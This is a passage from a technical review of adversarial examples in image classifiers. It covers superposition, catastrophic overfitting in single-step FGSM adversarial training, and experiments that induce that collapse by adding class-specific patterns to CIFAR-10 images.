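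$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the reading of feature j because they overlap with it. It stays small in a typical image because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their contributions add up. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of feature j by 0.5, although feature j itself hasn't changed.

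Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Rarer features lead to more superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable as the features became rarer. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In an 18-layer ResNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly. A second network, trained to break the ResNet's activity down into separate features, was more accurate when the ResNet was robust. In the ResNet's last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did, while FGSM examples activated hardly more than clean images. They could not change superposition in the ResNet directly, so they could not measure how much of the ResNet's vulnerability superposition causes.

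The strongest experiment is in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input consists of numbers that count as evidence for particular classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so one can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. Nobody can do this for photographs. The network is linear and passes the input through a layer of m units. When m equalled the number of classes, the class directions were perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial example, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. Adversarial examples appeared when there were fewer units than classes, and adding classes while m stayed fixed made the network steadily less robust.

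Attacks transferred between the same networks far more often when the networks arranged their class directions similarly. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged these directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations between inputs forced almost the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also report that PGD perturbations matched the direction their theory predicts, with a cosine of 0.92 or more. This match gives their theory limited support, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which is the best direction for attacking any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the attack formula alone doesn't identify superposition as the source.

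The evidence from image classifiers is correlational. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared the overlap between class directions with the effect of each attack on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so overlap between class directions explains little about the attacks in that case. Overlap in earlier layers may matter more, but they did not test it in the same way. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

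The proposal changes what "non-robust" means. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues propose that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features.

### Features and linearity together

Goh's formula for a linear feature combines the feature account with the linear explanation. Its first term, the correlation with the label, depends on the data and shows which directions are useful to a classifier. The second term, ε‖a‖₁/σ, contains the sum from the linear explanation, in which many small changes add up because they all push the same way, so a small step along these directions is enough for an attack. Dividing by σ makes an attack more effective along directions in which images vary little, which is Tanay and Griffin's point.

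The linearity and non-robust feature explanations conflict only if either is taken to be complete. Ilyas and colleagues argue that linearity can't be the whole explanation, since some adversarial examples break local linearity and less linear classifiers aren't more robust. Their first experiment also suggests this, because the same kind of network became more or less robust depending on its training images. Non-robust features can't be the whole explanation either, since the theorems about random weights show that a network that has learned no features can have adversarial examples one gradient step away.

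For FGSM training, the two accounts together suggest why a network might stop being locally linear. While the loss is nearly linear, FGSM reverses the non-robust features that the network relies on, and the training loss penalises their use. If the loss curves enough that FGSM no longer reverses these features, the network can use them again and fit the training images better. None of the experiments in this section tested this idea. Gorton and Lewis trained their small networks on a one-step attack, but they measured superposition and vulnerability, not local linearity.

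## Inducing catastrophic overfitting by adding a feature to the images

FGSM training might collapse because a network that escapes the attack can go back to using its non-robust features. This is hard to test on ordinary photographs because nobody can list their features, so Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, added a feature of their own. They chose perturbation budgets at which FGSM training works, added to every image a faint pattern that identified its class, and trained again. Training collapsed at some strengths of the pattern. In a longer paper, revised in 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment on more datasets.

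### Why they changed the data

In an ordinary training run, too many things change at once to tell from their timing what causes the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that researchers therefore need to induce a collapse in a setting where none would otherwise occur.

Inducing a collapse gives more specific evidence about its cause than preventing one. Noise, shorter steps and curvature penalties all prevent collapse at some budgets, and each suggests a different cause. But if two runs use the same network, attack and budget, and only the one with altered images collapses, the alteration must have contributed. CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255 or 6/255 suits this comparison because plain FGSM training doesn't collapse there.

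### Adding a pattern for each class

They replaced every image x with label y by

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y),$$

where v(y) is a fixed pattern for the class and β is its strength. All images of a class get the same pattern, in the test set as well as the training set. Every entry of v(y) is +1 or −1, so the pattern raises or lowers each colour value by exactly β. This puts β in the same units as the perturbation budget ε.

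The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took some of the lowest-frequency waves, which form broad areas of light and dark, and set every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1. The simplest such pattern brightens the left half of an image and darkens the right half. At a strength of 8/255, a colour value of 100 becomes 108 on the left and 92 on the right.

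They chose low frequencies because photographs also consist largely of broad light and dark areas, so a photograph's content can strengthen or weaken the evidence from the pattern. Broad patterns are also easy to recognise by eye in an adversarial perturbation.

The pattern always matches the label, but its robustness to attack depends on β and ε. Suppose one class has the left-right pattern and another has a pattern that brightens the top half and darkens the bottom half. A linear classifier can tell them apart by measuring how much better an image matches the first pattern than the second. On an image of the first class, the pattern moves this measurement by β toward the correct class, and an attack can move it back by up to ε.

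The photograph also affects the measurement. If its left half is 10 units darker than its right half before the pattern is added, it moves the measurement by 5/255 in the wrong direction. With β at 8/255, the total is 3/255 and the classifier is right, but an attack with a budget of 6/255 lowers the total to −3/255 and makes the classifier wrong. With β at 20/255, the total under the same attack is still 9/255, so the pattern alone is enough to classify the image correctly.

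Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove a general version for two classes with opposite patterns and a Euclidean budget. If a photograph can change the measurement by at most γ, a classifier that uses only the pattern is always right when β is greater than γ, and it withstands any perturbation shorter than β − γ. To be robust at a budget of ε, the classifier must therefore also use what the photograph shows unless β is at least ε + γ.

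### Results at four budgets

They trained 18-layer ResNets with FGSM for 30 epochs at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, varying β from zero upwards. They measured robust accuracy at the same budget using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts and averaged the results over three runs.

Clean accuracy was about the same as on unmodified CIFAR-10 when β was below ε, and almost 100% when β was above ε. At ε = 2/255, robust accuracy followed the same trend at a lower level, and training never collapsed. At ε = 8/255, training collapsed at most pattern strengths, but it also collapses on unmodified images, so those runs provide little evidence about the pattern's effect.

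The informative budgets are 4/255 and 6/255, which both showed three regimes. The table gives an example of each regime at 6/255. Its second column is β − ε, the part of the linear measurement that remains after the attack, excluding the photograph's own contribution.

| Pattern strength β | Left after the attack | Result of FGSM training | What the network relies on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
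| 2/255 | −4/255 | about as robust as on unmodified images | the photographs |
| 8/255 | 2/255 | collapse | the pattern |
| 20/255 | 14/255 | almost perfect clean and robust accuracy | the pattern |

When β is well below ε, an attack can more than cancel the pattern. A network that relied on the pattern would have a high loss on attacked images, so during training the network learns to ignore it and use the photographs, as it would have if the pattern had not been added.

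When β is well above ε, the attack can't hide the pattern. The network can then classify every image robustly from the pattern alone, so the task is easy and its robust accuracy is high.

When β is close to ε, the pattern predicts the label very well on clean images but poorly under attack. A robust network has to combine the pattern with the content of the photograph, because neither works as well alone. In this range, FGSM training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero, even though the same network trains robustly at the same budget on images without the pattern. In the 2022 experiments, the collapse occurred when β was slightly greater than ε. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that combining the two kinds of feature makes the loss more curved, until FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations.

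The first and third regimes also serve as controls. The patterns are the same at every strength and match the labels perfectly, yet training collapses only in the middle range. The collapse therefore depends on whether the attack can almost, or just barely, overcome the pattern. Adding an unfamiliar pattern, or one that perfectly predicts the label, is not enough to cause it.

The 2023 title uses "non-robust" slightly loosely for the added features. At a strength of 8/255 and an attack budget of 6/255, the pattern still points to the correct class on average after the attack, which makes it a weak robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The workshop version more accurately describes it as mildly robust. The pattern's important property for this experiment is that it is enough to classify clean images, but not all of them under attack.

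### Which features the network uses

High accuracy on images with the pattern doesn't reveal whether a network looks at the pattern, the photograph or both. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore trained networks with β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, and tested each one on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set:

- images with the pattern of their own class, as in training
- unmodified images
- images with the pattern of a different class, following a fixed reassignment, so that every picture of a cat might carry the pattern for dogs

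In all three versions, the correct answer is what the photograph shows. A network that used only the photographs would score the same on all three. One that used only the pattern would be right almost always on the first version, do no better than chance on the second, and be wrong almost always on the third.

Ordinary training produced a network of the second kind. Its clean accuracy was very high with the correct patterns, close to chance without them, and almost zero with the shuffled ones. It learned hardly anything from the photographs because the pattern was easier to learn and was enough to classify the images.

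PGD training on the same images gave a network that used both the photographs and the added pattern. It did better than chance on unmodified images, and even on images with the pattern for the wrong class, so it must have used the photographs. It did better still when the correct pattern was present, so it must have used the pattern too. PGD training also didn't collapse, so the pattern causes a collapse only in combination with an attack that can fail.

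At first, the network trained with FGSM resembled the PGD network. Its robust accuracy rose, and it used both sources of information to classify images from all three test sets. Around epoch 8 (epoch 10 in the workshop version), robust accuracy fell to zero. Clean accuracy stayed high on images with the correct pattern but dropped on unmodified images and on those with shuffled patterns. From then on, the network behaved like the one from ordinary training.

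The feature account predicts this, because once the attack fails, nothing forces the network to use the photographs, and it switches to the easier feature. On ordinary CIFAR-10, collapsed networks still classify most clean images correctly, so a similar switch between natural features would be hard to notice.

Accuracy on unmodified images might also have dropped simply because the network was trained on images that all have a pattern, which made images without one unfamiliar. The shuffled set helps to rule this out, since its images do have patterns and accuracy fell there too. The test can't show whether the network changed features slightly before or after the attack failed, because both happened within about the same epoch. It also measures only what determines the network's answers, so it wouldn't detect any information about the photographs that the network kept in its hidden layers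 but didn't use.

The same test at the other two strengths, where training didn't collapse, confirms what the networks learned. At 2/255, accuracy was the same on all three test sets, so the pattern made no difference. At 20/255, clean and robust accuracy were almost perfect with the correct patterns, very low without them and close to zero with the shuffled ones. This network is extremely robust by the usual measure but almost useless on real photographs. Robust accuracy measures how well a network handles small changes to images like those in its test set, so a high value doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise the objects in them.

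### Other datasets, patterns and attacks

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment in other settings, because the collapse could have been peculiar to one dataset and set of patterns. Each time, they chose a budget just below the one at which FGSM training collapses on unmodified images. For budgets in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, they used the corresponding one-step attack.

| Setting | Budget used | Budget at which unmodified images collapse | Pattern strength at which training collapsed |
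|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low-frequency patterns | 4/255 and 6/255 | 8/255 | slightly above the budget |
| CIFAR-10, random patterns | 6/255 | 8/255 | close to the budget |
| CIFAR-100, low-frequency patterns | 5/255 | 6/255 | slightly below the budget |
| SVHN, low-frequency patterns | 4/255 | 6/255 | close to the budget |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack | 1.5 | about 2 | close to the budget |

The longer paper adds experiments on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100 and with a wider network, so the effect is not specific to small images, ten classes or one architecture.

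The CIFAR-100 experiment used patterns from the hundred lowest frequencies, one for each class. Training collapsed at a strength β slightly below the budget ε instead of slightly above it. So no exact rule such as "β must exceed ε" holds across datasets, although the dangerous range is always near ε.

The random patterns consist of independent +1s and −1s, which look like static. Each of the three runs used a new set, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set. These patterns resemble photographs much less than broad areas of light and dark do. If the colour values of an image typically lie 0.25 from their average, they change a measurement of a random pattern by only about 1/255. The added feature evidently doesn't need to resemble the photographs closely, though even 1/255 can matter when β and ε are nearly equal.

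The ℓ2 result is weaker evidence. A budget of 1.5 is larger than researchers normally use, and roughly matches the ℓ2 length of a full FGSM perturbation at 7/255. The plotted robust accuracies reach only about 20%, so there was little robustness to lose. At a budget of 1, training didn't collapse at any pattern strength tested. FGSM training with the pattern did collapse at 4/255, even though a perturbation of that size has an ℓ2 length of only about 0.87. One-step training with ℓ2 budgets may be harder to disrupt in this way.

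On ImageNet-100, only AutoAttack revealed that the networks of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had collapsed. Someone who tested them only with PGD would have seen high clean accuracy and high measured robustness, mistaken this for the harmless third regime, and concluded that the pattern made the networks robust. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, because PGD and AutoAttack gave consistent results there.

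### From an added pattern to natural collapses

At 4/255 and 6/255 on CIFAR-10, the runs that collapsed differed from those that didn't only in the images, so the added pattern caused the collapse in those runs. The replications make an accident very unlikely. The pattern causes collapse only when the attack is as weak as FGSM and the budget is large enough, since nothing collapsed at 2/255. It is best described as lowering the budget at which single-step training fails.

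The experiment doesn't show that a feature of this kind causes the collapse on unmodified images at 8/255. Different causes can lead to the same failure. The added pattern is identical in every image of a class and always matches the label, whereas natural features vary from image to image, predict the label imperfectly and occur together in large numbers. Nobody has yet identified a natural feature in CIFAR-10 that causes the collapse as the added pattern does.

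The workshop abstract reports a causal link between the structure of the data and the onset of catastrophic overfitting. That claim is justified for the altered images. The later version's title refers only to inducing catastrophic overfitting, but in the text Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call features like the added one its most likely cause in general. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the injection experiment alone doesn't establish it.

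A better test of natural collapses is to remove features instead of adding them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, out of the CIFAR-10 images. FGSM training then no longer collapsed at 8/255, but it still did at 16/255. The result at 8/255 suggests that fine detail contributes to the natural collapse there. This fits what Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in a small network, where a single filter that detects edges, and so responds to fine detail, destroyed local linearity. The features that remain after filtering may be enough to cause the collapse at 16/255, or something else may cause it. Filtering is also less precise than adding a known pattern, because it removes all fine detail, whether or not that detail predicts the label.

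Changing the network can have a similar effect. Image classifiers repeatedly shrink the image as it passes through their layers, and careless shrinking turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski describes a shrinking operation that avoids aliasing and reports that it prevents catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training without changing the data. However, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still saw catastrophic overfitting when they tested it at 16/255.

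*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) found several other changes that prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10 without adding or removing any chosen feature:

- hiding some of the pixels, even the same ones each time
- moving the filters across the image in larger steps
- replacing the ReLU with a smooth response function
- penalising the weights of the first layer

An 18-layer network trained this way reached 49.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 46.4% under AutoAttack, so its robustness was not an artifact of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues had noticed that the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs also affect whether training collapses.

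The images therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves. Features may still play a role, because some of these changes probably affect which features a network learns. Hiding pixels and taking larger steps make fine detail harder to use, and penalizing the first layer may suppress the filters that detect it. A smooth activation function more likely helps by changing the shape of the loss directly instead, because it removes the ReLU's jumps in the gradient.

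Observations of natural collapses give the feature account some indirect support. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks features that several classes share, such as wheels on cars and trucks. During single-step training, the network used more of these shared features as it became more robust, and almost none after the collapse. Similarly, the network trained on images with the added pattern dropped information that it had needed for robustness. But the shared features and the robustness disappeared together, so this can't show which loss caused the other.

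Other explanations do not require such a feature in the images. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* proposes that the network learns information carried by the attack's perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare these perturbations to the hidden triggers that attackers plant in training data, and write that the field still lacks a systematic explanation. Pan attributes a collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to weight drift that barely changes the training loss.

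## How learning to combine features raises curvature

FGSM training collapses when the added pattern is enough to classify clean images but not attacked ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this by a chain of four steps:

1. A network under attack can't rely on an easy but fragile feature alone, so it learns to combine that feature with others that are harder to learn.
2. Combining them makes the loss more curved around the images.
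3. Once the loss is curved enough, FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations.
4. With no working attack to punish the fragile feature, the network goes back to using it alone.

The workshop paper presents this as a plausible explanation and calls parts of it conjecture. Each step needs its own evidence, because the pattern could also cause a collapse in some other way.

### What a classifier can do with the pattern alone

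The first step assumes that a feature can be sufficient on clean images and insufficient under attack. For a linear classifier that uses only the pattern, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' two limits, β > γ for clean accuracy and β − γ for robustness, follow from one line. Let every photograph x have length 1, and add βu to the photographs of one class and subtract it from those of the other, where the pattern u also has length 1. The classifier takes the sign of the image's component along u. For an image of the positive class, this component is

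$$u\cdot(x+\beta u)=u\cdot x+\beta\;\ge\;\beta-\gamma ,$$

where γ, the overlap, is the largest component that any photograph has along u, in either direction. A perturbation of length r can lower the component by at most r, so its sign stays correct as long as r is less than β − γ.

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, the classifier gets every clean image right, since β is greater than γ, but it is only guaranteed to withstand perturbations up to a length of 0.5. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can push the worst-placed image from 0.5 to −0.1 and change its predicted label. At this budget, the classifier fails only on photographs that pull towards the wrong class by more than 0.2. Classifying those correctly requires other evidence, which can only come from the photograph.

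Without overlap, the same pattern would withstand perturbations up to 0.8, and the network would not need the photograph. The model therefore predicts collapse when β lies between ε and ε + γ, here between 0.6 and 0.9. This fits the collapses on CIFAR-10 but not those on CIFAR-100, which occurred with β slightly below ε.

The model supports the first step but not the second, because a classifier can combine two features without any curvature. Suppose the photographs contain a second feature, along a direction w perpendicular to u, that always points to the correct class with a strength of at least 0.4. Neither feature alone withstands an attack of length 0.6. Their sum is at least 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the attack can lower it by at most 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, so the sum is a robust linear classifier.

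### A task with no linear robust solution

To show that robustness can require a non-linear rule, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues construct a different task. Each input has one ordinary number x₁ followed by a string of random bits. A hidden set of k bits determines the parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The label is a separate coin toss, and x₁ depends on both:

| Label | Parity | Where x₁ lies |
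|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | from ρ to ρ + ε |
| 0 | 0 | from ρ − ε to ρ |
| 1 | 0 | from ρ + 2ε to ρ + 3ε |
| 0 | 1 | from ρ − 3ε to ρ − 2ε |

The label is 1 exactly when x₁ is above the threshold ρ, so a linear classifier that uses only x₁ is perfectly accurate. But in half of the inputs x₁ lies within ε of ρ, so an attacker who can change x₁ by ε can push all of these across the threshold.

In exactly those inputs, the parity equals the label. A robust classifier can therefore use x₁ when x₁ is far from ρ and the parity when x₁ is close to ρ. A small perturbation can't change the parity, because the classifier first rounds each bit to 0 or 1. The parity is useless by itself because it matches the label only half the time.

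Any robust classifier for this task has to compute the parity of the bits. Inputs with x₁ just above ρ and just below it have opposite labels and opposite parities, and a tiny change can move x₁ to ρ in both cases, so that they differ only in their bits. No linear rule can compute the parity. With two bits, the parity is 1 for 01 and 10 but 0 for 00 and 11, and no weighted sum with a cutoff separates these pairs. A polynomial that computes the parity of k bits needs degree k.

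Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the non-linear classifier as withstanding perturbations up to ε, but the last case of their proof covers only perturbations up to ε/2. At that smaller radius, the linear rule still gets three quarters of the inputs right. The gap in the proof looks fixable. If the classifier uses the exact value of ρ and switches between its two rules at a distance of ε from ρ, it withstands any perturbation smaller than ε, provided that ε is below ½ so that rounding still recovers the bits.

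Nakkiran (2019) had already described a similar but more extreme construction in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. One number in the input reveals the label, but a perturbation can erase that number. The remaining bits also determine the label, but no program can compute the label from them much better than by guessing without running for an exponentially long time. Nakkiran called the first number an "easy but fragile" feature, and the added pattern plays a very similar role.

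In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) studied points in a plane, clustered around whole-number coordinates. A straight line separates the two classes but runs too close to some clusters to be robust. A classifier that rounds each point's coordinates to whole numbers and checks whether their sum is odd or even stays accurate under larger perturbations. Its boundary looks far more complicated, but the two kinds of classifier are about equally complex by a standard statistical measure. They conclude that the complexity comes from the representation, because a rule that is convoluted in terms of pixels can be simple in terms of better features. They also found that adversarial training produces more complex boundaries in practice.

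These proofs show that an accurate classifier can be simple while every robust one is complicated. They don't establish the second step of the chain, because they concern a different kind of non-linearity. FGSM needs the loss to be nearly linear within the budget around a single image. The robust classifier in the parity task gives the same answer everywhere within its guaranteed radius of each input, so its answers have no local curvature to measure. Its complexity lies entirely in how its answers differ between inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real network's loss has to become curved near the training images while the network learns such a rule.

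### Curvature during training

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured curvature, the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, throughout training on images with the added pattern. They used a pattern strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, settings at which FGSM training collapses.

Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training, well before catastrophic overfitting began. Under PGD it levelled off soon after epoch 10. Under FGSM it began rising much faster around the same epoch, and stopped only when accuracy against the training attack reached its maximum. The FGSM network finished with about 100 times the curvature of the PGD network.

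Curvature rises early in both runs, even though PGD training doesn't collapse on these images. This suggests that the rise isn't just a symptom of collapse, and that something about learning these images robustly increases curvature whichever attack training uses. The attack matters afterwards because PGD can find a peak in the loss partway to the limit of the budget, so training lowers it, while FGSM steps over it.

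This can be reconciled with the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, because they started from a network that ordinary training had already made highly curved. A network with random weights is nearly linear, so its curvature can rise a lot during adversarial training and still end up far below that of an ordinarily trained network. Their measurements also give some support to the idea that curvature is tied to the features a network uses. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the ordinarily trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, meaning that the loss then bent most along the directions that mattered most for the network's answer.

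However, a rise in the largest eigenvalue doesn't always make FGSM less accurate. The eigenvalue grows when the loss becomes steeper, even if its shape stays the same, but FGSM's accuracy depends on how much the loss bends relative to its slope. Gradient alignment doesn't depend on steepness, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run on unmodified CIFAR-10 it was higher just before the collapse than before training. Some of the early rise in curvature may therefore be harmless. Alignment could also have missed a real change, because it compares gradients only at random points. Pan saw the FGSM and PGD directions diverge before a collapse, but only shortly before it, long after curvature had begun to rise.

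The final hundredfold difference is harder to explain by steepness. In Kim and colleagues' collapsing run, the squared length of the gradient grew about 35-fold, so the gradient itself became about six times as long. If the runs are even roughly comparable, most of the increase comes from bending rather than steepness.

### Removing the overlap

The two curvature curves show that curvature rises, but they don't show that combining features is the reason. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed the images so that the network had nothing to combine. They removed from each photograph every component along the ten class patterns and then added the pattern for its class as before:

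$$\tilde{x}^{\perp}=P_{V^{\perp}}(x)+\beta\,v(y).$$

Here V is the set of patterns, and P projects the photograph onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. This removes at most ten of the photograph's 3,072 directions, so a person would still recognise most of what is in it. In the linear model, the projection sets γ to zero, which eliminates the range of strengths between ε and ε + γ, where the pattern is sufficient on clean images but not under attack.

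FGSM training didn't collapse at any strength β or budget ε tested. The network didn't use the pattern when β was below ε, and didn't use the photograph when β was above ε. Curvature stayed low throughout, under both FGSM and PGD, at the settings that had previously made it rise sharply.

This experiment is the most direct evidence for the second step. The pattern, its strength, the network and the attack were the same as before, and only the overlap between the pattern and the photograph was removed. Together with the original experiment, it shows that in these images the collapse requires the pattern and the photograph to interact.

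It is less clear that combining the features raises the curvature of the loss. At a strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, removing the overlap also removes any reason to learn the photographs. Learning photographs robustly is hard, and could raise curvature by itself. It would help to test a network that is forced to learn difficult features under attack, with no easy feature to combine them with. Until then, the second step is a well-supported conjecture for the altered images.

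### What the hidden layers contain

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also looked for a link between curvature and what the network had learned about the photographs. They repeatedly fitted a linear probe during the network's training. The probe was a separate logistic regression model that classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images from the activations of the layer before the output. Because the probe is simple, it can do well only if the network has already turned the content of the photographs into a usable form. The network trained only on images with the added pattern, so any content the probe could use was a by-product of learning to classify those images.

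| Training | Accuracy of the probe | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | rises throughout | rises, then levels off |
| FGSM, before the collapse | rises as fast as with PGD | rises |
| FGSM, after the collapse | falls | stays very high |
| Either attack, overlap removed | stays low | stays low |

While training works, the network learns more about the photographs as its loss becomes more curved. When it doesn't need the photographs, neither change occurs. The second step predicts this pattern, although learning and curvature may rise together because both depend on something else.

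After the collapse, curvature stays high even though the probe's accuracy falls. If curvature only reflected how much the network had learned about the photographs, it should have fallen too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that by then it serves a different function. As long as the loss stays highly curved, FGSM stays harmless, and the network can keep its loss low with the pattern alone.

The probe measures what information the hidden layers held, whereas the earlier test with correct, missing and shuffled patterns showed only what determined the network's answers. At the collapse, those answers stopped following the photographs, but the probe's accuracy only began to fall then and kept falling over the following epochs. The hidden layers therefore still held information about the photographs that the output no longer used. This order fits the fourth step, in which the attack fails first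 and the network loses the harder features afterwards. It counts against the reverse explanation, that the network lost those features first and became vulnerable as a result.

### How the attack loses sight of the pattern

The third step is that curvature makes FGSM ineffective. This is visible in the perturbations of images with a known pattern. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations clearly resembled the class patterns, with some noise from the photographs, so the attack was cancelling the feature that the network relied on most. After the collapse, the perturbations looked like noise and no longer lined up with the patterns, even though the network now relied on the patterns almost entirely.

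In both ordinary and robust networks, perturbations usually point along the features that the network uses. A gradient unrelated to those features doesn't help the attack find the network's weaknesses. The same change appears on unmodified images as the fall in gradient alignment, and Teymourian and colleagues found harmful perturbations at 2/255 that a full step passed over. The third of the four steps is therefore the best established. But there is no fixed amount of curvature at which FGSM must fail, because Sivashankar and Selvam trained a small network whose robustness kept rising after it had lost much of its local linearity.

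Remedies that keep the loss nearly linear should help only if the pattern causes the collapse through curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained on the altered images with GradAlign, which penalises gradients that disagree, and with N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before the attack. Both could still prevent the collapse, but GradAlign needed a larger penalty and N-FGSM needed more noise than on unmodified images. The pattern apparently makes the loss more prone to curve, so a stronger remedy is needed to prevent it. GradAlign gives the clearer evidence because it acts on the gradients directly, while noise also changes the training images.

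Evidence for the fourth step also comes from collapses that nobody induced. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) compares networks by their kernels, which describe how strongly a training update on one image changes the network's output on another. The kernels of networks trained with FGSM differed completely from those of robust networks. The paper concludes that a collapsed network depends on only some non-robust features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a loss of shared features, which also suggests this. Neither paper identifies the natural feature that the network falls back on, so for unaltered images the fourth step is supported only by the resemblance between these collapses and the induced ones.

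### Testing the chain on ordinary images

On unmodified CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that curvature changed in the same way as with the added pattern. It first rose under both attacks, then levelled off under PGD and exploded under FGSM as robust accuracy collapsed. Natural and induced collapses therefore look alike in these measurements. The chain would explain this if photographs already contain easy, fragile features that a network has to combine with harder ones.

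Fine detail is a reasonable candidate. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how far an image has to move along coarse and fine patterns before a network changes its answer. On ImageNet and handwritten digits, the distance was short for coarse patterns and long for fine ones. On CIFAR-10 it was similar for both, which suggests that networks trained on CIFAR-10 use details of every size. They then filtered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies. A network trained on the filtered images still reached 89.67% test accuracy, but it had become largely insensitive to fine patterns. A network tends not to respond to a direction if there is nothing to learn from it in the training data.

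With this filter, FGSM training no longer collapsed at 8/255 but still did at 16/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to what N-FGSM achieves on unfiltered images, with no change to the attack or the loss.

Grabinski had also focused on fine detail, but for a different reason, after observing that aliasing inside the network increases when FGSM training collapses. For example, if one row of a network's internal image alternates between +1 and −1, keeping every second value can leave only +1s. This turns a fine ripple into a broad bright area, which an attacker can use to imitate a coarse feature. FrequencyLowCut pooling prevents this by converting the internal image into frequencies, discarding those too high for the smaller size, including the ripple, and converting the rest back.

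The table shows the effect on FGSM training with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD attack used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| How the network shrinks the image | Accuracy under FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Blurring first | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Wavelets | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FrequencyLowCut | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

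Blurring, which weakens high frequencies without removing them, didn't prevent the collapse. FrequencyLowCut also worked on a wider network, reaching 38.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, where the wavelet method scored zero. FrequencyLowCut does little without adversarial training. After ordinary training, it raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of only 1/255 from 7.15% to 10.00%.

When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried this operation, they obtained 45.9% at 8/255 and 0.0% at 16/255, the same limit as with filtered images. The chain can explain this limit, because whether a feature is fragile depends on the budget. Coarse features that survive an attack at 8/255 may not survive one at 16/255. The network would then have to combine them with something harder, and curvature would rise again. This is consistent with the role of β and ε in the altered images, but nobody has tested it on natural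 features. Without a way to identify fragile features in advance, this explanation could fit a collapse at any budget.

The control experiment also makes the filter result harder to interpret. FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 collapses at 8/255, one of the budgets tested. Once Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had removed the ten coarse directions from the photographs, training at this budget no longer collapsed, even when the added pattern was at strengths where the network did not use it and had to learn from the photographs. Removing a little coarse content thus prevented collapse at 8/255, as removing all the fine detail had. Perhaps natural collapses involve an interaction between coarse and fine features, and removing either prevents them. Or 8/255 may be so close to the point of failure that many unrelated changes can prevent collapse, as the variety of remedies in *Bag of Tricks for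 FGSM Adversarial Training* also suggests. In that case, the filter's success at 8/255 is weak evidence that fine detail starts the collapse.

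## Other explanations: shortcuts, triggers and weight drift

On ordinary photographs, the feature-combination explanation depends on a fragile feature that nobody has identified. Most other explanations are based on the attack's perturbations, which can themselves encode the label. Another is based on weight drift that barely changes the training loss.

### Self-fitting

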